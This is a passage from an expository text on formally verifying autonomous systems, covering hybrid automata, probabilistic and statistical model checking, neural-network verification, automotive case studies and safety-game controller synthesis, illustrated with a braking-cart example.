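A clock always rises at the same rate, but the cart's distance to a wall shrinks faster when the cart moves faster. In a *hybrid automaton*, each location, or mode, has its own differential equations. While the cart brakes, its distance *x* and speed *v* follow *x*′ = −*v* and *v*′ = −*b*, where the prime marks a rate of change and *b* is the strength of the brake. Variables can also jump when the mode changes or the system hits something. For example, a ball's velocity reverses when it bounces off the floor.

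No algorithm can decide for every hybrid automaton whether it can reach a bad state. Kamireddy (2018) explains in *Real-Time Systems Modeling and Analysis* that the proof uses a simple computer with two counters that can run any program. A hybrid automaton can imitate this computer by storing a counter with value *n* as, say, 1/2ⁿ, so that halving the stored number adds 1 to the counter. An algorithm that could always tell whether the automaton reaches the mode "finished" could therefore tell whether any given program halts, which is impossible.

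The question can be undecidable even when the motion is simple. *Time-bounded Reachability for Hybrid Automata* (2012) points out that letting clocks stop and start again is enough. Researchers have looked for restrictions that make the question decidable. *Hybrid Automata for Formal Modeling and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015) discusses resetting a variable whenever its rate of change switches. This doesn't fit a braking cart, because the cart's position does not jump when the driver brakes. Another restriction is to consider only runs up to a fixed duration. *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (2011) proves that this works if the rates lie between constant bounds and are never negative, but not if they can have either sign. This restriction doesn't fit a braking cart either.

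Engineers therefore do not expect an exact answer for every model. One option is to compute a set that contains every state the system can reach and possibly some others. Suppose the cart is 5 metres from the wall, moves at 3 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s². It stops after 4.5 metres. A crude tool might divide time into intervals and assume that the cart travels through each one at the speed it had at the start of that interval. With one-second intervals, the tool gets 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 metres and reports a possible crash. With half-second intervals it gets 5.25 metres, which is still too far. With intervals of a tenth of a second it gets 4.65 metres, which proves that the cart stops in time.

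Such a set is a sound abstraction, though it can cause false alarms. Tools such as SpaceEx and CORA use much tighter bounds. The computation required still grows with the number of variables, and errors can build up over a long run, especially when the equations are nonlinear, as they are for a turning car.

In *Model Checking Collision Avoidance of Nonlinear Autonomous Vehicles*, Gu, Seceleanu and colleagues used this idea to make a steering vehicle simple enough for UPPAAL to check. An earlier result bounds how far such a vehicle can stray from its planned path, so they replaced its real motion with the path plus a safety margin *L*. They checked positions only at regular intervals, short enough that no obstacle could travel further than *L* between checks. UPPAAL then tried every way an obstacle could appear and move, calling the actual collision-avoidance code at each step.

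The original code failed in every scenario. Sometimes it steered the vehicle towards the obstacle, and when the two met head-on, the vehicle kept backing up and returning until the obstacle hit it at the edge of the map. An improved version passed every scenario with one obstacle. One of these, in which the obstacle could switch between three speeds, had 12.3 million states and took a minute to check. The improved code failed with two obstacles. Checking whether the vehicle still reached its destination in that case took 43 minutes and involved 227 million states.

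The proof behind the regular intervals omits the case of an obstacle that passes the outside of a corner in the path. Such an obstacle can be just over *L* away at two successive looks but only about 0.87 *L* away halfway between them. A somewhat larger margin would fix this.

The other way around undecidability is to write a proof with the help of a computer. André Platzer's *differential dynamic logic* has formulas of the form [*α*] *φ*, meaning that *φ* holds after every possible run of *α*, where *α* can contain both program steps and differential equations. For the braking cart, the claim is

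*v*² ≤ 2*bx* → [*x*′ = −*v*, *v*′ = −*b* & *v* ≥ 0] *x* ≥ 0

In words, a cart with enough room at the start never passes the wall while it brakes. The part after "&" ends the braking once the cart has stopped. The proof does not require solving the equations. The rate of change of *v*² − 2*bx* is 2*v*(−*b*) − 2*b*(−*v*) = 0, so this quantity stays constant while the cart brakes. If it is zero or negative at the start, it remains so, and *x* is always at least *v*²/(2*b*), which cannot be negative.

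This is the continuous counterpart of the invariant *d* ≥ *v*(*v* − 1)/2 from the previous section. The proof covers every speed, distance and brake strength, whereas the interval calculation covered a single starting point. The prover KeYmaera checks each step, and Gu and colleagues cite several groups that have used it to verify robots and collision avoidance. As with proof by hand, a person usually has to find the right invariant, and a failed attempt may not produce a counterexample. The final arithmetic can also become extremely slow as the number of variables grows.

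### The cart with an unreliable brake

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) consists of a set of states, an initial state, the actions available in each state, and the probability *P*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) that action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s*′. Once a *policy* fixes the action for each state, only the probabilistic transitions remain, and the MDP becomes a *Markov chain*.

Let *p*(*s*) be the lowest probability of ever reaching a bad state from *s* that any policy can achieve. It is 1 if *s* is bad. Otherwise,

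*p*(*s*) = minₐ Σₛ′ *P*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) × *p*(*s*′)

For each action, the sum is the average risk of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, and the minimum is the risk of the best action. If the equation has several solutions, the smallest gives the correct risks. At (5, 0), for example, the cart can stand still for ever, and for that action the equation only requires *p*(5, 0) to equal itself. The smallest solution gives a risk of 0 there, which is correct.

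Suppose that each time the original cart brakes, there is an independent one-in-ten chance that the brake fails and the speed stays the same. Speeding up and holding the speed always work.

- At (0, 1), the cart has to brake. If the brake fails, the cart moves one cell and hits the wall, so the risk is 0.1.
- At (1, 1), braking stops the cart nine times out of ten and otherwise takes it to (0, 1). The risk is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Holding the speed would lead to (0, 1) for certain, with a risk of 0.1, and speeding up would cause a crash.
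- At (3, 1), the cart has room for two more attempts. The risk is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 at (2, 1) and 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 at (3, 1).
- At (2, 2), a working brake takes the cart to (1, 1). A failed brake takes it to (0, 2), where it crashes whatever happens next. The risk is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109.

The corrected controller from the previous section, which was provably safe with a reliable brake, goes through (2, 2) at full speed and then rolls up to the wall. It crashes if the brake fails at (2, 2), with probability 0.1, or if the brake works there but fails at (0, 1), with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the total risk of a crash is 0.19. A cart that never exceeds speed 1 and stops one cell short of the wall has a risk of 0.01.

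These figures depend on the assumption that failures are independent. If a brake that has failed once stays broken, the risk at (3, 1) is 0.1 instead of 0.0001.

*Value iteration* solves the equation by starting with 1 for bad states and 0 for all others, then repeatedly recomputing every state's value from the previous round's values. After *n* rounds, each value is the lowest probability of a crash within *n* steps.

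| Round | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.109 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.109 |

These values settle after four rounds, but in other models they can keep rising for ever, so programs often stop when the changes become small, which can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose a machine repeats a task, and each time it has one chance in ten million of crashing and an equal chance of finishing safely. The true risk that it eventually crashes is 0.5, but a program that stops once a round changes the result by less than a millionth would stop immediately and report a risk of almost zero. Safer programs also compute an upper bound and continue until the two bounds nearly meet.

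PRISM and the newer checker Storm automate these calculations. In PRISM's language, braking at (1, 1) looks like this:

`[brake] d=1 & v=1 -> 0.9:(v'=0) + 0.1:(d'=0);`

The query `Pmin=? [ F crash ]` returns the lowest crash probability, and `Pmax` the highest. A shield can use these probabilities to block actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. State explosion is again the limit, since the checker has to compute a value for every state. Decision diagrams help less than they do in ordinary model checking if most states have different values.

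### Estimating a probability from random runs

*Statistical model checking* avoids storing the states. It generates random runs of the model, counts how many violate the requirement, and calculates how far the result may be from the true probability. To keep the error below *ε* with a confidence of 1 − *δ*, it is enough to generate

*n* = ln(2/*δ*) / 2*ε*²

runs. Henkel and colleagues, whose tool found the fault in the block-moving robot, allowed an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, for which 18,445 runs are enough. This number does not depend on the size of the model, though larger models often have longer runs. In a test with a robot on a grid, their running time grew in proportion to the grid's size, while that of BehaVerify, a tool based on exhaustive checking, grew exponentially. BehaVerify was faster on grids up to about 110 cells wide, and its answers cover every run.

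Sampling handles rare events poorly. If 10,000 runs of the cart start at (3, 1), where the risk of a crash is 0.0001, there is a 37% chance that none crashes. Sampling also needs a rule for making every choice in the model. It can estimate the risk of one controller, but without a further search it cannot find the lowest risk that any controller could achieve.

Sampling and exhaustive checking work well together. In one of Dolog and colleagues' sessions, Claude predicted that a network message would miss its deadline with a probability of 1/64, or about 0.016. Sampling showed that this was wrong, putting the probability between 0.027 and 0.038. An exhaustive check then found a second combination of clock offsets that caused a delay, which made the true probability 2/64, or about 0.031. In another variant, only 3 of 2,000 random runs missed the deadline, while the exhaustive search found such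 a run in half a second.

### Controllers that contain a neural network

All these methods depend on knowing what the controller does in each state. If the controller is a neural network, its rule consists of thousands or millions of numbers that nobody can interpret. However, many networks are built from simple units that output max(0, *z*), where *z* is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs. Each unit has only two cases, outputting 0 if *z* is negative and *z* otherwise.

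Suppose a small network takes the cart's distance *d* as input and outputs the speed 2 − max(0, 2 − *d*). A program can prove that this speed never exceeds *d* by checking two cases. If *d* is at most 2, the speed is *d*. If *d* is greater than 2, the speed is 2, which is less than *d*. The proof covers every real number, including untested values.

With 300 units there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases. In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett, David Dill (the co-inventor of timed automata) and others published Reluplex, an algorithm that splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to. They tested it on the 45 networks of ACAS Xu, an experimental system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 units, and some checks took more than a day. Later tools first calculate the range of values each unit can take, which often rules out one of the two cases. Their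 annual competition, VNN-COMP, has included image classifiers with millions of parameters. For networks of that size, the tools usually check a narrow property, such as whether tiny changes to one particular picture can change the network's answer.

Correctly verifying a single decision also doesn't prove that the whole run is safe, so the check has to include the cart as well as the network. The tiny network above never requests a speed greater than the distance, but it drives the original cart into the wall on the same run as the faulty controller in the previous section.

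*COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) does this for a network that orders blood platelets for a Dutch blood bank. Platelets keep for about five days and demand is random, so the bank risks both shortages and waste. The model is an MDP whose states contain the day of the week, the pending order and the stock of each age. COOL-MC starts in the initial state, runs the network to get its order, adds every state that the day's demand could lead to, and repeats this for each new state. The resulting Markov chain, which is the one the network's policy induces, has 5,209 states, compared with 1,684,220 in the full MDP. The tool only needs to run the network, not analyse its internals.

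Storm calculated a 2.9% probability that the bank would run out within 200 steps, or 100 days. In about half of these cases, the stock went from five units or more to nothing in a single step, so the staff would have had no warning. COOL-MC can also change the policy and repeat the check without retraining the network. Replacing every order of 14 units with an order of 6 hardly affected the risk of running out.

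The full MDP was still small enough for Storm to solve, and the lowest possible risk of running out was about 3 in 10 billion. The comparison is a little unfair, because the network also had to limit waste, but it suggests that an exact solution is better where one is possible. COOL-MC is more useful for models too large to solve, as long as the policy visits only a small part of them. It requires a finite list of actions. The network in this study also received the exact state of the stock, whereas a robot that sees through a camera would need a model that includes the camera's errors.

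## What checks of robots and self-driving cars have found

In the survey by Azaiez and colleagues, model checking is by far the most common formal method for autonomous robots. Run-time verification, in which a monitor checks the robot while it operates, is second and appears in 24 of the 181 papers.

Azaiez and colleagues started with 20,764 search results from the ACM Digital Library, IEEE Xplore and Google Scholar. They cut these to 428 with keyword filters, then read the papers and kept 181 about machines that move around and act with some independence. The counts are rough because the search terms included model checking, run-time verification and theorem proving, which probably favours all three, and because they did not search Springer's database, which doesn't allow bulk export.

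Model checking was also the most common method in an earlier survey by Matt Luckcuck and colleagues, published in 2019 and covering papers up to 2018. Since then, the share of papers that combine several formal methods has risen from 13% to 17%. Run-time verification has grown since 2013, and more papers now use probabilities or compute a plan or controller directly from the requirement. Some of these differences may come from the newer survey's broader search. Work on robots with machine-learned parts has increased since 2018 but still amounts to at most six papers a year. These papers compute controllers from requirements noticeably more often than other papers.

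Such counts show which methods researchers try, but not whether the methods find anything. The best evidence on that comes from a few detailed case studies, most of them about cars.

### A highway planner at Bosch and Cariad

The fullest industrial account is *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* (2024), by König, Heinzemann and colleagues. It covers the Highway Pilot, a motorway driving system that Bosch and Volkswagen's software company Cariad were developing. The system's behaviour planner decides when to accelerate, brake or change lanes, and other software then works out the exact path. Programmers kept changing the planner's C++ code, so a handwritten model would soon have been out of date. The paper describes tools that automatically translate each new version into the language of the model checker nuXmv. König and colleagues used these tools on the part of the planner that decides whether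 to move into the faster lane, more than 1,000 lines of code.

Programmers still have to tell the tools which variable in the planner corresponds to which variable in the traffic model, for example that "agent.v" and "ego.v" both mean the car's own speed. They do this with short comments in the C++ code. Programmers with no experience of model checking could usually keep these comments up to date themselves.

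The traffic model has three straight lanes, with all cars going the same way. Every second, each car except the automated one chooses a whole-number acceleration between −8 and 6 m/s². It may also begin a lane change, complete it quickly or slowly, or abandon it halfway. König and colleagues wanted this traffic to be rougher than real traffic, but they ruled out crashes that no planner could prevent. The automated car can always avoid a collision by staying in its lane and braking at once, at up to 8 m/s². It also has perfect sensors and carries out every command exactly.

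nuXmv found two ways to violate the requirement that the automated car never hits a car in front of it. Both arise because the planner stores only the nearest car ahead and the nearest car behind in its own lane and in each neighbouring lane.

In the error called *lead vehicle occlusion*, car A drives directly in front of the automated car, and car B is further ahead in the same lane:

1. The planner stores A as the car in front. It doesn't store B.
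2. B brakes hard while A starts to move into the middle lane and accelerates.
3. A is still partly in the lane, so the planner goes on treating it as the car in front. Because A is pulling away, the planner takes the road to be clearing and speeds up.
4. A leaves the lane, and the automated car hits B.

Better sensors would not prevent this crash, because the sensors in the model already detect everything and the planner ignores B. Storing two cars per lane would not be enough either, because there could be three cars in front, with the furthest stationary and the nearer two pulling out at the last moment. The same argument works for any fixed number of cars. König and colleagues conclude that the planner has to keep enough distance to brake in time in the worst case.

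The other error, *double merge*, involves a car two lanes away:

1. The automated car is in an outer lane and decides to move into the middle lane, which is free. It switches on its indicator.
2. It waits two seconds before it moves. Meanwhile, a car in the opposite outer lane also starts to move into the middle lane. The planner doesn't notice, because it looks only one lane across.
3. The automated car moves over just as the other car completes its own lane change, and they collide.

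As in the Remote Agent, the program checks a condition, waits, and then acts as if the condition still held. This error is easier to fix than the one involving the hidden braking car. The planner could cancel lane changes more readily, or it could also keep track of cars crossing into the neighbouring lane from the far side. The other driver could arguably have avoided the crash, but the automated car is at least partly to blame.

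König and colleagues confirmed the errors by replaying both counterexamples in a simulator with the complete driving software. They acknowledge that ordinary testing could have found the errors too, though with considerably more effort. With the model checker, nobody had to think of a hidden car or a double merge beforehand.

One practical drawback of the method is that nuXmv tends to return essentially the same counterexample until somebody fixes the error. The researchers got two different counterexamples from the same version of the planner only because they forbade the automated car to change lanes in one check. In a company, where a fix may take weeks, developers would need a way to skip a known error and look for the next one.

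### Run times, and what a proof would mean

König and colleagues report average times for the real planner, both for bounded checks and for unbounded ones, which could also prove that it never crashes:

| Other cars | Bounded check | Unbounded check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to about 1 minute | 30 seconds |
| 2 | up to about 1 minute | 1 to 7 hours |
| 3 | about 2 minutes | 16.6 hours |
| 4 | about 2 minutes | 5.7 days |
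| 5 | about 5 minutes | not reported |
| 10 | 19.6 minutes | not reported |

The developers were willing to wait about two minutes for results after each code change, four hours overnight, and five days or more before a release. Bounded checks with up to four other cars finished within the two-minute limit. Two other cars may well be enough for finding errors, since adding more never revealed a new kind of error. The project's highest estimates of how many cars are needed to cover every relevant situation on a straight three-lane road were four or five.

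The unbounded figures look better than they should because they leave out runs that somebody had to stop. With three or four other cars, many runs went on for days or weeks without finishing. The planner still contained errors, so the researchers expected every run to end in a counterexample. The 5.7 days, which come from a single run, are therefore not the time it took to prove the planner safe. Small changes to the planner or the traffic model could make a run two or three times as long. Once the planner is correct, a bounded check keeps searching to greater depths until somebody stops it.

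The only proof that the automated car never causes a crash is for a simplified planner of about 100 lines, which the researchers wrote because they could not publish the real one. The simplified planner had the same two errors as the real one. After fixing them, the researchers used nuXmv to prove that there was no remaining crash for which the car would be to blame.

König and colleagues say it is unclear what such a proof means for a real car. Replaying a counterexample in the simulator shows whether it is a false alarm, but no similar test shows what the model leaves out. The model's traffic is deliberately approximate, and the researchers have not established that it covers everything real drivers do. The model also assumes perfect sensors, which certainly makes it more favourable than reality.

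The one-second steps are another possible gap. Two cars whose speeds differ by 10 m/s move ten metres, or about two car lengths, relative to each other in each step. These steps were short enough to find real errors, but the researchers leave open how short they would have to be for a convincing proof. The planner's code also contained no loops or recursion, either of which could make checking much harder. In principle, the tools could translate a neural network written in C++, but the researchers consider this infeasible with current methods.

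### When a component fails

The highway planner's errors occur while everything in the car works. Engineers have also used model checking on the software that takes over when something breaks. If a car is automated enough for the driver to look away from the road, it has to keep steering and braking by itself for a while after a failure, rather than simply hand back control.

Fritzsch, Schmid and Wagner (2020), in *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking*, checked the design of a car's control system at the University of Stuttgart and BMW. The design has a main system, a backup, and logic that switches between a normal mode and three fallback modes. The model includes 42 failures, such as a broken control unit, a lost connection or a power cut. A table lists the mode the car must switch to for each pair of failures. Because the order of failures matters, checking every single failure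 and every pair required 42 + 42 × 42 = 1,806 combinations. The team wrote 38 LTL formulas and checked the relevant ones for each combination.

The team had to rewrite some of the formulas before NuSMV could handle them. One required that two particular fallback modes never both be used during the same drive. The team first wrote this with an operator that means "at some point in the past", which made the check unacceptably slow. It then added a variable to the model for each mode. The variable becomes true when the mode is first used and stays true. The new formula required only that the two variables never both be true, and NuSMV could check it quickly.

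Even so, searches with BDDs ran out of memory or ran for hours. The team switched to bounded checking with a limit of 70 steps and finished all 1,806 combinations in about 30 hours on a 40-core computer. Each step represents 10 milliseconds, so the check covers only the first 0.7 seconds of operation. That is long enough for the system to start up, which takes 15 steps, and to respond to failures that occur soon afterwards.

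Fritzsch and colleagues report no design error found by the check. But building the model exposed gaps in the specification, which didn't fully explain how to handle two failures in a row. The team had to decide, for example, that overlapping and successive failures should lead to the same result. In the model, all control units act at the same instant, while the real ones take turns exchanging messages. When the team let the units run independently, NuSMV allowed a unit to pause for any length of time and produced many false alarms. The team went back to simultaneous steps, so the check could miss errors that depend on which unit acts first.

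In *Design and Formal Verification of a Safe Stop Supervisor*, Krook, Svensson and colleagues (2019) tested a checked supervisor program on an electric research car at KTH, a university in Stockholm. The car had to drive from one car park to another. It had one planner for car parks, one for roads, and one for stopping safely at the roadside after a failure. The supervisor chose between them. If the safe-stop planner failed too, the supervisor ordered the car to brake as hard as possible.

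The researchers wrote seven requirements in LTL, such as

G (*sensor failure* → F (*safe stop* ∨ *emergency stop*))

SPIN proved all seven in 247 seconds. The researchers also gave it a formula that was supposed to fail, which stated that the car never reaches its goal. SPIN found a counterexample in 0.6 seconds, showing that the car could complete a trip in the model. The researchers then simulated a GPS failure on the real car. The supervisor activated the safe-stop planner, and the car stopped beside the road.

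One of the published formulas is missing a pair of brackets. It is meant to allow a safe stop only if something has failed *and* the safe-stop planner has succeeded. As printed, the condition about the planner applies only to the last failure in the list, not finding a path through the second car park. The printed formula would therefore allow a "safe stop" after a sensor failure even if the planner had found no safe path. The version that SPIN checked may well be correct, but a proof of the printed version would not have revealed the mistake.

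The proof shows that the supervisor makes the right choice, but not that the car always ends up somewhere safe. For example, an emergency stop in the middle of a busy lane satisfies the formula above. The proof also assumes that the planners and brakes work as described and that the car detects its own failures. Krook and colleagues note that these components are typically harder to verify formally. They translated the supervisor into SPIN's language by hand, which could have introduced errors.

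Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and colleagues check the code that makes such decisions directly. They write it as a *rational agent*, a program with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. Their checker, an extension of Java PathFinder, runs the agent's code with the different information it could receive. A requirement can therefore refer to what the agent believed when it acted.

Researchers have applied model checking to the agent code that controls vehicles in platoons, groups of vehicles that follow a leader at close range. One requirement is that a vehicle never starts to join a platoon unless it believes that the leader has agreed. Checking agent code is too slow for a whole platoon, so the researchers checked the agent of a single vehicle and used the model checker UPPAAL for the timing of the group. The proof covers only the agent's reasoning, so if a faulty radio makes the agent believe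 that the leader has agreed, the agent can satisfy the requirement and still cause an accident.

### Counterexamples as plans

A model checker can also choose a robot's next actions while the robot is running. It checks the claim that the robot can never reach its goal, and a counterexample gives the steps for reaching it. For the cart, the claim is G ¬(*d* = 0 ∧ *v* = 0), which means that the cart never comes to rest at the wall. One counterexample is the run (5, 0), (4, 1), (2, 2), (1, 1), (0, 1), (0, 0), which the cart can follow to park.

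The difficulty in using a model checker to plan a robot's movements is speed. In an earlier experiment with a simulated car, SPIN needed only about 20 milliseconds to find a way to overtake, but preparing the model and exchanging messages took about 3 seconds. Chandler, Porr and colleagues (2025) avoided this delay in *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* by writing a very small model checker into the robot's own program.

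Their robot drives straight ahead until its laser scanner detects an obstacle. A simple robot would then turn left or right without considering what comes next, and in a corner it may turn back and forth between the walls. Chandler and colleagues' robot instead uses the latest scan to fill in a model with 15 states, which represent positions it could reach by turning and driving. A state is *safe* if the robot has enough room there, and *clear* if it can see no obstacle in the direction it would be facing. The checker receives the formula

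¬(*safe* U (*safe* ∧ *clear*))

which means that no safe path leads to a clear one. A counterexample is a plan with up to four steps, for example to turn left, drive a short way, turn left again and carry on.

The robot runs on a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer. Planning took at most 21.62 milliseconds, well below the researchers' limit of 100 milliseconds. They had the robot drive out of a dead end 45 times with the model checker and 45 times with a simple controller that looks only one step ahead. The model checker caused no collisions and the simple controller caused three. In two pairs of five-minute runs in a larger enclosure, the model checker again caused no collisions, while the simple controller caused six. The simple controller also left the robot stuck in a dead end for 89 seconds in one run and for a total of 79 seconds in the other.

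Unsurprisingly, these results show that looking several steps ahead helps. The researchers did not test the robot with other planners that look ahead, so the results don't show that model checking is better than those. With only 15 states, the method amounts to an ordinary path search. It assumes that nothing else moves while the robot carries out its plan, and it cannot yet steer towards a destination. The robot once needed three plans in a row to get away from the dead end, so it might still get trapped elsewhere.

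### Counterexamples as test scenarios

A model checker usually can't search the behaviour of a neural network that drives a car, but it can generate difficult situations for testing. Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta did this in 2025 with the model checker nuXmv and the driving simulator CARLA, in *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*.

They divided the road around the automated car into a grid of three by three cells, with the car in the middle. Two other cars can each occupy any of the eight outer cells. A scenario requires these cars to reach one arrangement, *A*, and later another, *B*. nuXmv receives the claim that this never happens:

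¬F (*A* ∧ X F *B*)

The counterexample contains the speeds and lane changes that bring the two cars from *A* to *B* without a crash. Goyal and colleagues selected 144 of the 8⁴ = 4,096 possible combinations. They ran each combination in four kinds of weather and with three starting positions, which gave 1,728 runs for each of four AI driving programs. All four programs were among the top six in a public CARLA competition at the time.

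| Driving program | Runs in which it hit a car in front | Runs in which it missed its goal | Runs that followed the planned scenario | Scenarios achieved at least once (of 144) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interfuser | 253 | 229 | 816 | 90 |
| TCP | 19 | 1,020 | 235 | 64 |
| TF++ WP Ensemble | 228 | 230 | 610 | 86 |
| LAV | 222 | 743 | 231 | 35 |

TCP had the fewest crashes because it stopped whenever another car approached in the next lane, and it therefore missed its goal in 59% of the runs. Checking only the safety property "never crash" would have ranked it far ahead of the others, so Goyal and colleagues also checked the liveness property "eventually reach the goal".

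In one of the crashes, Interfuser was driving in heavy rain at night. One car moved into its lane from the left, and another followed from the right at close range. Interfuser kept accelerating after the second car was already in its lane and braked only after hitting it. The same scenario did not lead to a crash in the other three kinds of weather.

The crash figures probably overstate how badly the programs drive. The other cars in the simulator follow a fixed script and don't react to the automated car, so they may cut in too close for any driver to avoid a crash. Interfuser crashed about three times as often when the other cars started four metres behind it, because they then cut in more closely. Unlike the traffic model for the Bosch and Cariad planner, the simulator doesn't guarantee that the automated car can always avoid a crash.

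Many runs also failed to produce the planned scenario. Even Interfuser, which did best, followed the plan in fewer than half of its runs. Cars in nuXmv's model brake at up to 4.6 m/s², but some in CARLA reached 15 m/s². The AI programs also varied their speed by about 1 m/s when it was constant in the model, which was enough for another car to end up in the wrong cell. In CARLA, the weather affected only the cameras, so wet roads were no more slippery than dry ones. All four programs drive at no more than 5 m/s (18 km/h), so the tests provide little evidence about motorway speeds.

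### Use in production

Model checking has little documented use in cars that people can buy. Fritzsch and colleagues quote an earlier report on eight years of work at the truck manufacturer Scania, which states that formal verification "is not yet state-of-practice in the automotive industry". One reason was that the engineering documents meant to supply the requirements were highly ambiguous. Four years later, König and colleagues still found only a few studies in which companies had used formal methods in production or to verify parts of a product.

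The researchers' own project is among the strongest examples, because the planner was part of a system that Bosch and Cariad intended to sell, and the tools found errors while its programmers were still working on it. The companies used model checking alongside simulation and test drives, to find errors earlier. The researchers mention proofs as a possible argument for approving a future release, but do not report that anyone has approved a car on that basis. Chip makers such as Intel are much further along in their use of proofs.

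## Controller synthesis and run-time enforcement before shields

When a model checker finds a fault in a controller, somebody has to repair it and run the check again. Shields draw on two older lines of research that try to avoid this cycle. In *reactive synthesis*, an algorithm computes the controller from its specification, so that it is correct by construction. In *run-time enforcement*, a monitor watches an unverified program and steps in when the program is about to break a requirement.

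### Church's problem

In 1957, the logician Alonzo Church asked for a method that turns a requirement on a circuit's inputs and outputs into a circuit that meets it, or determines that no such circuit exists. *History-Deterministic Parity Automata* (2025) traces reactive synthesis to this question.

A specification can be consistent and still be impossible to meet. For example, G (*g* ↔ X *r*) requires a circuit to turn on its output *g* exactly when its input *r* will be on at the next step. Many runs satisfy this formula, so it is consistent, but the circuit would have to predict its input to meet it. Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications*, calls this clairvoyance. A specification is *realisable* if some system can meet it whatever inputs arrive.

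J. Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber solved Church's problem in 1969 by treating it as a game, an idea that *The Church Synthesis Problem with Parameters* (2007) credits to Robert McNaughton. Two players take turns forever, one choosing the inputs and the other the outputs, and the output player wins if the run satisfies the requirement. Büchi and Landweber proved that one of the players can always force a win, that an algorithm can determine which one, and that the winner needs only finite memory. A winning strategy for the output player is therefore a circuit of the kind Church wanted. The method was far too slow to use because, for the logic in which Büchi and Landweber wrote requirements, its complexity outgrows any fixed tower of exponentials. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues call this complexity "non-elementary" in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (2011).

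The synthesis methods of the early 1980s, including the one in Clarke and Emerson's founding paper on model checking, used temporal logic instead. They accepted a specification if at least one model satisfied it, and extracted the program from that model. Pnueli points out that such programs work only if their environment cooperates fully. For example, a car built this way might depend on every other driver giving way.

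In 1989, Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner required the program to satisfy its LTL formula in every possible environment, including a hostile one. They showed that this takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, roughly 2 to the power of 2ⁿ for a formula of length *n*. For *n* = 10, that is more than 10³⁰⁸. One exponential comes from translating the formula into a Büchi automaton. This automaton may be nondeterministic, meaning that the right transition can depend on what happens later in the run. Model checking can search all the transitions, but a controller has to act before those later events occur, so the algorithm must first make the automaton deterministic, which adds the other exponential. Pnueli later recalled that the result discouraged research on synthesis for a long time.

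### Safety games

Synthesis is much easier if the system only has to stay out of certain states. The problem is then a *safety game*, which Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) define in *Shield Synthesis* by a finite set of states, an initial state and a subset of states that count as safe. The players are the environment and the system, and each turn has three parts:

1. The environment chooses an input.
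2. The system sees the input and chooses an output.
3. The current state and the two choices determine the next state.

The system wins if the game stays in safe states for ever. The *winning region* is the set of states from which the system can win whatever the environment does. An algorithm computes it by removing the states that the system cannot defend:

1. Start with *W*₀, the set of all safe states.
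2. Remove every state in which the environment has an input that leaves the system no output leading back into the current set.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round removes nothing.

If *δ*(*s*, *x*, *y*) is the state that follows *s* after input *x* and output *y*, each round computes

*W*ᵢ₊₁ = {*s* ∈ *W*ᵢ : ∀*x* ∃*y* *δ*(*s*, *x*, *y*) ∈ *W*ᵢ}

The algorithm always finishes, because every round except the last removes at least one state. In the game, the system can still choose its output, so the algorithm removes a state only if every output fails. A model checker searching backwards from a crash marks a state as bad if even one step from it leads into the bad set, because the controller is already fixed.

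In the cart example, the system chooses the next speed, and for now the environment has no choices. All 24 states start as safe, and the crash is a separate, unsafe state. The first round removes (0, 2), (0, 3) and (1, 3), because even full braking from these states takes the cart into the wall. The second round removes (2, 3), where holding the speed causes a crash and braking leads to (0, 2). The third round removes nothing, so 20 states remain.

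| Speed | *d* = 0 | *d* = 1 | *d* = 2 | *d* = 3 | *d* = 4 | *d* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | wins | wins | wins | wins | wins | wins |
| 1 | wins | wins | wins | wins | wins | wins |
| 2 | out in round 1 | wins | wins | wins | wins | wins |
| 3 | out in round 1 | out in round 1 | out in round 2 | wins | wins | wins |

These 20 states are exactly the ones that satisfy the braking rule *d* ≥ *v*(*v* − 1)/2. For speeds 0, 1, 2 and 3, the rule requires a distance of at least 0, 0, 1 and 3. It works on a track of any length, because braking takes a moving cart from (*d*, *v*) to (*d* − (*v* − 1), *v* − 1). The rule holds in the new state if

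*d* − (*v* − 1) ≥ (*v* − 1)(*v* − 2)/2

which simplifies to *d* ≥ *v*(*v* − 1)/2. A cart that satisfies the rule can therefore keep satisfying it by braking. A cart that violates the rule will still violate it after braking, and any other choice leaves it faster and closer to the wall. It has to crash by the time it slows to speed 1, since the rule allows every distance at that speed.

IC3 excluded the same four states when it proved that a particular controller was safe. The game can be solved without a controller, and its result applies to every controller. Of the cart's 60 possible steps, 36 begin and end in the winning region. A controller that starts in this region never crashes if it takes only these steps, but eventually crashes if it takes any other.

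The environment matters once it has a choice, such as whether the cart skids when it brakes. If the environment can cause a skid at every step, only the six states in which the cart stands still are winning. If it can cause just one skid per run, 14 states are winning before the skid happens. A skid adds the most stopping distance at the highest speed, so the rule becomes *d* ≥ *v*(*v* + 1)/2. When the initial state lies outside the winning region, no controller can meet the requirement, and the environment's winning strategy shows why, much as a counterexample does.

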